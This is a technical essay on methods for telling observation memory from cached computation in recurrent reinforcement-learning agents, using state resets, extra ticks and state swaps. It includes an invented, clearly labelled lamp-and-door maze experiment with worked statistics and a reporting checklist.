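Some networks solve harder problems when they run for longer than in training. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) trains recurrent networks on easy examples of three types of problem, then runs them for more iterations on harder ones, where they generalise better than feed-forward networks. It takes each answer from the iteration at which the network is most confident, which is not necessarily the last. This makes sense if the aim is to solve the problem, but it can hide overthinking, because a network that found the answer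 at iteration 20 and lost it by iteration 50 could still be marked correct.

For an agent, choosing the most confident tick carries an additional risk, because an agent committed to a bad plan may be very confident. It is also unfair to compare an agent that can choose among 21 ticks with one that must use its third tick. Plotting the solve rate separately for each number of ticks avoids both problems and shows whether performance levels off or declines.

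*DART* (2026) attributes much of the difficulty of generalising from easy to hard problems to the severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions. It changes how the network is trained, but leaves the recurrent architecture as it is and does not teach the network when to stop.

### Ticks and carried state

The number of ticks determines how much a network can compute within one environment step, but we can't infer from it alone what the network carries to the next. Ghugare and colleagues' policies gained from recurrent steps although they carried nothing between environment steps. A DRC may gain just as much while carrying over most of a plan, so measuring how performance changes with the number of ticks is not enough to tell the two apart.

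Sensitivity to the number of ticks does not rule out observation memory. Suppose an agent needs three ticks to store the lamp's colour in the part of its state that lasts. If the experimenter allows only one tick while the lamp is lit, the agent reaches the junction without having stored the colour and has to guess. Adding ticks at the junction would not help, because the lamp has gone out.

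## Combining the tests: a worked example

Neither a reset nor extra ticks alone can show whether an agent carries memory or computation from step to step, but combining them gets closer to an answer. The experimenter erases the state, then lets the network run on the current observation for longer than usual. The network can recompute a route through a visible maze, but it can't recover the colour of a lamp that has gone out.

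Wang and colleagues tested a transformer agent that carries its past in a summary of four vectors. On a maze that it attempted repeatedly, one variant of the agent reached fewer and fewer goals, until it did worse than an agent without a summary. The decline disappeared when they wiped the summary at every attempt, so something in the summary must have caused it. But wiping removes everything at once, so they couldn't tell what it was.

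### Erasing the state and then adding time

An agent that normally runs $N$ ticks per step now starts every step from a fixed replacement state $s^0$ and runs $M > N$ ticks:

$$\tilde s_t = f^{M}(s^0, i_t).$$

The encoded observation $i_t$ depends only on $x_t$, so the new state does too. For any fact $y$ about the past, such as the colour of the lamp, it follows that

$$P(y \mid \tilde s_t, x_t) = P(y \mid x_t)$$

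however large $M$ is. (If the agent's position reveals the colour, the right-hand side is better than chance, so the precautions against such leaks still apply.) Anything that returns with extra ticks must therefore be something the network can work out from what is in view.

If something doesn't return, it may have been a memory, but it's also possible that $M$ is too small or that the network can't plan from $s^0$ however long it runs. Results from Sokoban show why these other explanations matter. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained agents with and without a carried state and varied the number of layers within each step. At the smallest of three computing budgets, the best agent without a carried state scored much lower than the best agent with one, even though it had eight layers rather than four. At the largest budget, agents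 without a carried state were still improving at 16 layers but had not caught up.

The whole board is in view, so the failure of extra layers to make up for missing computation does not show that the carried state was a memory. The extra layers may not have helped because the budgets were fixed, so a deeper network had to have fewer or narrower parallel parts in each layer.

The experimenter also needs to give the intact agent $M$ ticks. Guez and colleagues found that extra time helps DRC agents even when their state is intact, so some of the recovery after a reset may be improvement that the intact agent would show too. Extra ticks can also make an agent worse, and then the combined test underestimates what the network can rebuild.

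One way to choose $M$ is to run the network until its action probabilities settle. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in an agent that carries nothing between steps and applies the same transformer block up to 16 times to each observation. The agent stops when the KL divergence between the action probabilities of two successive loops falls below a threshold. In Sokoban episodes it solved, the agent ran about 6 loops when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In episodes it failed, the number of loops was not meaningfully related to the number of remaining pushes. A network can settle on a bad answer, so the experimenter should also check that $M$ ticks restore performance in a task that requires no memory.

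### An invented experiment

The numbers in this example are invented. At every step, an agent sees a whole maze from above, including a red door and a green door. On the first step only, a lamp shows the colour of the door that leads to the reward. The experimenter chooses the colour by tossing a coin. The episode ends when the agent enters either door. The agent starts in a passage with one way out, so its first move reveals nothing about the colour.

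The agent normally runs 3 ticks per step. The experimenter has found that 30 ticks are enough for it to plan a route in these mazes from an empty state. The resets begin on the second step, and each condition has 1,000 episodes.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Intact | 90% |
| Reset at every step, 3 ticks | 30% |
| Reset at every step, 30 ticks | 45% |

The reset lowers success by 60 points, and the extra ticks restore 15 of them. The experimenter attributes those 15 points to computation, since the network can plan its route again when it has time, and the other 45 to the lost cue. The final success rate of 45% supports this reading because it is half the original 90%, as one would expect from an agent that finds its way as well as before but has to guess the door.

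If the two reset conditions use separate sets of episodes, the standard error of the 15-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70 + 0.45 \times 0.55}{1000}} \approx 0.021,$$

or about 2 points. The difference is seven times as large, so the choice of episodes is very unlikely to explain it. If both conditions use the same episodes, and the agent succeeds in 180 of them only with the extra ticks and in 30 only without them, the standard error is about 1.4 points. Neither figure includes variation between training runs.

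### Why the shares don't add up

To test whether computation accounts for a quarter of the loss and memory for three quarters, the experimenter leaves the lamp lit throughout the episode and applies the same reset. Success falls from 90% to 60%. Because the agent can always see the colour, the whole 30-point loss comes from computation. This is twice the 15 points attributed to computation in the original experiment, although the agent and the reset are the same, so the original result does not establish that split.

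Counting how often the agent reaches each door explains the difference:

| Condition | Right door | Wrong door | No door | Right door, lamp always lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, 3 ticks | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Intact, 30 ticks | 90% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Reset at every step, 3 ticks | 30% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Reset at every step, 30 ticks | 45% | 45% | 10% | 90% |

To succeed, the agent has to reach a door and the door has to be the right one. The intact agent does both in 90% of episodes. Without its stored computation, it reaches a door only two thirds as often. Without the cue, half of the doors it reaches are wrong. Together, these give

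$$0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.30.$$

The extra ticks remove the factor of 2/3, so the agent now reaches a door in 90% of episodes instead of 60%. But it still guesses the colour, so half of the additional arrivals are at the wrong door and success rises by only 15 points.

The apparent shares also depend on which loss the experimenter reverses first. Starting from 30%, restoring the computation adds 15 points and then restoring the cue adds 45. In the opposite order, each adds 30. Measured separately from the intact agent, losing the computation costs 30 points and losing the cue costs 45, which makes 75, although losing both costs only 60. The difference of 15 points is

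$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.15.$$

In these episodes, the agent lacks both a workable route and the right colour. Either loss alone would have made it fail, so adding the two losses counts these episodes twice.

The factors 2/3 and 1/2 are therefore more useful to report than shares of the loss, because they don't depend on the order, provided that losing the cue doesn't change how hard it is to reach a door. The experimenter can check this by comparing $30/45$ with $60/90$. Both are 2/3, and with 1,000 separate episodes per condition, the standard error of the difference between the ratios is about 0.04.

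In a real experiment, the ratios could easily differ, for example if an agent that has lost the colour always heads for the nearer door. Suppose that with 3 ticks after each reset, the agent can reach the nearer door in 80% of episodes and the farther one in 40%. With the lamp lit, each door is the correct one half the time, so the agent succeeds in 60% of episodes, as before. With the lamp dark, it reaches the nearer door in 80% of episodes, and that door is correct in half of them, so it succeeds in 40%. Extra ticks would then raise success in the dark by only 5 points, from 40% to 45%, even though the agent depends on computation just as much when the lamp is lit.

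### Moving the cue to another maze

The agent's choice of door did not recover, so the experimenter has inferred that the agent remembered the cue. A swap can test this directly. The donor is an episode in a different maze where the lamp showed the opposite colour. At the fifth step, the experimenter puts the donor's state into the recipient episode, lets the network run for 30 ticks on the recipient's maze, and then does not intervene again.

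Suppose the agent reaches the door of the donor's colour in 84% of episodes, the door of the recipient's colour in 4%, and neither in 12%. Measured against the recipient's lamp, its success rate is only 4%, far below the 45% after a reset. If the agent had merely lost the colour, about half of its arrivals would have been at the right door. Only 4 out of 88 were, so the donor's state must have supplied the wrong colour.

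The agent also found its way through the recipient's corridors, where the donor's route would have run into walls. It therefore carried over the cue but not a finished route, and worked out a new route to the door. The agent might have stored the door's position instead of a colour, so the doors should stand in different places in the two mazes. An agent that heads for where the donor's door stood has carried over a position.

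Other results are less informative. If the agent reaches the two doors equally often, the donor's state may not have contained the colour, or the 30 ticks may have erased it, as they would in a path-independent network. The experimenter can repeat the swap with fewer ticks to see whether the donor's colour then affects the choice. If the agent mostly reaches the recipient's door, something outside the swapped state still reveals the recipient's colour, perhaps the direction the agent had already walked.

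### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the result each explanation predicts in this maze if it is the only one at work. The thinking steps come after the lamp goes out. A dagger marks results that at least one other explanation also predicts.

| Explanation | Reset at every step | Swap from another maze, opposite cue | Thinking steps | More or fewer ticks at every step | Reset plus extra ticks |
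|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation memory | Success falls † | Agent goes to the donor's door | No gain † | Either may do harm † | Agent reaches a door but guesses which |
| Cached computation | Success falls † | First moves follow the donor's route | Gain if the plan was unfinished | Fewer do harm, more may help † | Success returns † |
| Computation within a step only | No change | No change | No gain † | Fewer do harm, more may help † | No loss to reverse |
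| Harm from an off-distribution state | Success falls † | Errors that fit neither episode | No gain † | Either may do harm † | Success returns if the network settles † |

Changing the number of ticks does not distinguish between any of the explanations. For example, Rusch and colleagues' agent belongs in the third row by design because it carries no state from one step to the next. Versions trained with 4 or 8 loops did substantially worse than one trained with 16, but an agent that also cached a plan could show the same pattern. Resetting the state at every step would distinguish the two agents if the plan took more than one step to rebuild.

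A fall in performance after a reset is ambiguous too. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes a test that fixed simulated robots' LSTM states at their average values from normal runs. This reset had a slight effect on agents trained without domain randomisation (random variation of the simulated environment during training) and a significant effect on those trained with it. The paper concludes that recurrent processing is useful when training includes randomisation. That seems reasonable, but the reset can't show whether the agents were remembering earlier images or continuing a computation.

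In the combined test, success can return either because the network has planned again or because it has recovered from a strange starting state. Comparing short and long routes can help distinguish the two, as it can with a reset alone. If the agent needs as many extra ticks for a door three squares away as for one twenty squares away, it is probably recovering from the reset.

### Published experiments that come close

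No published study seems to have reset a trained agent and then varied how many extra ticks it gets on the current observation, though several have done part of this.

The closest match is Bansal and colleagues' work on maze solvers, which are not agents. After they set the activations to zero, networks that receive the maze at every iteration needed more than 20 iterations on average to solve it again. When they instead kept the activations and moved the end of the maze two steps closer to the start, the same kind of network found the new solution in very few iterations. This suggests measuring cached computation by the number of ticks it saves, which doesn't depend on how the task turns mistakes into failures. The comparison is rough because moving the end of the maze changes the problem only slightly. These tasks also gave the networks nothing to remember, so the results can't show the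 other half of the prediction, that a choice stays at chance.

Anil and colleagues combined a state swap with extra computation time, again in networks that were not agents. They ran their networks on five bit strings for 32 iterations each, then ran 128 iterations on another string from each of the five resulting states. This tests path independence, but the whole problem remained available as input throughout, as in the mazes.

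The nearest case among agents is a partial reset by Taufeeque and colleagues, who erased a DRC's path channels and refilled them with what the network could compute from a zero state in one step (three ticks). They did not vary the amount of recomputation, but an experimenter could do so by replacing the refill with $f^M(0, i_{t-1})$ and raising $M$ from three. If the network can rebuild its plan from an empty state, the solve rate should rise back towards the intact agent's level, since almost all of Sokoban's state is visible.

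This experiment would not require training a new agent, because the network is public. Taufeeque and colleagues have already done the other half of the test by giving the network thinking steps with its state intact. Probes like those of Bush and colleagues could then show whether the network rebuilds the plan it lost or forms a different one that works equally well.

In Dang and Rawlinson's mazes, agents with and without a carried state reached the goal in about 99% of episodes after enough training. But the agents without a carried state had learned to solve the mazes without one, and Dang and Rawlinson did not vary how many recurrent steps the agents ran before each move. They suggest that future agents could carry their state over only some of the time during training, to keep the state from becoming too uniform. Such agents would also suit the combined test, because they would have experienced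 empty states mid-episode.

Anokhin and colleagues also used probes to compare the plans of two agents with carried states. The two-layer agent's plans were less complete at first but caught up with the four-layer agent's over the next few steps, and the two agents performed almost equally well. If the two-layer agent catches up by continuing its earlier computation, a reset at every step should hurt it more than it hurts the four-layer agent, and extra ticks should reduce the difference. Nobody seems to have tested this. Extra ticks would also be unfamiliar to these agents, which run their layers only once per step.

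### Order of work and reporting

The experimenter should choose the number of ticks while the cue is still visible, so that the results of the memory test can't influence the choice. A sensible order is:

1. Test the intact agent with the cue always visible and with the cue on the first step only. Go on only if it does nearly as well in the second case.
2. Give the intact agent extra ticks in both versions and record any gain or loss.
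3. With the cue always visible, reset the state at every step and raise the number of ticks until success stops rising. If it stops well below the intact agent's level, find out why before going on.
4. Show the cue on the first step only, and run the reset with and without the extra ticks on the same set of mazes.
5. Repeat the resets with a different replacement state, and compare short routes with long ones.
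6. Swap in states from other mazes with the opposite cue, and run the extra ticks before the agent moves. As a control, use donors with the same cue.

The published account should state:

- everything the network receives besides the current image, such as earlier frames, its last action or a clock;
- whether the agent met resets or varying numbers of ticks during training;
- which parts of the state the experimenter replaced, with what values, at which steps and how often;
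- how many ticks the network ran in each condition, how the experimenter chose that number, and whether the extra ticks came before one action or before every action;
- the success rate in every condition, including the intact agent with extra ticks, and not only the differences;
- how often the agent reached the right door, the wrong door and no door;
- how many episodes and how many separately trained networks the experiment used, whether the conditions shared episodes, and the standard errors;
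- for swaps, how the donor and recipient differed and how often the agent followed each of them or neither.
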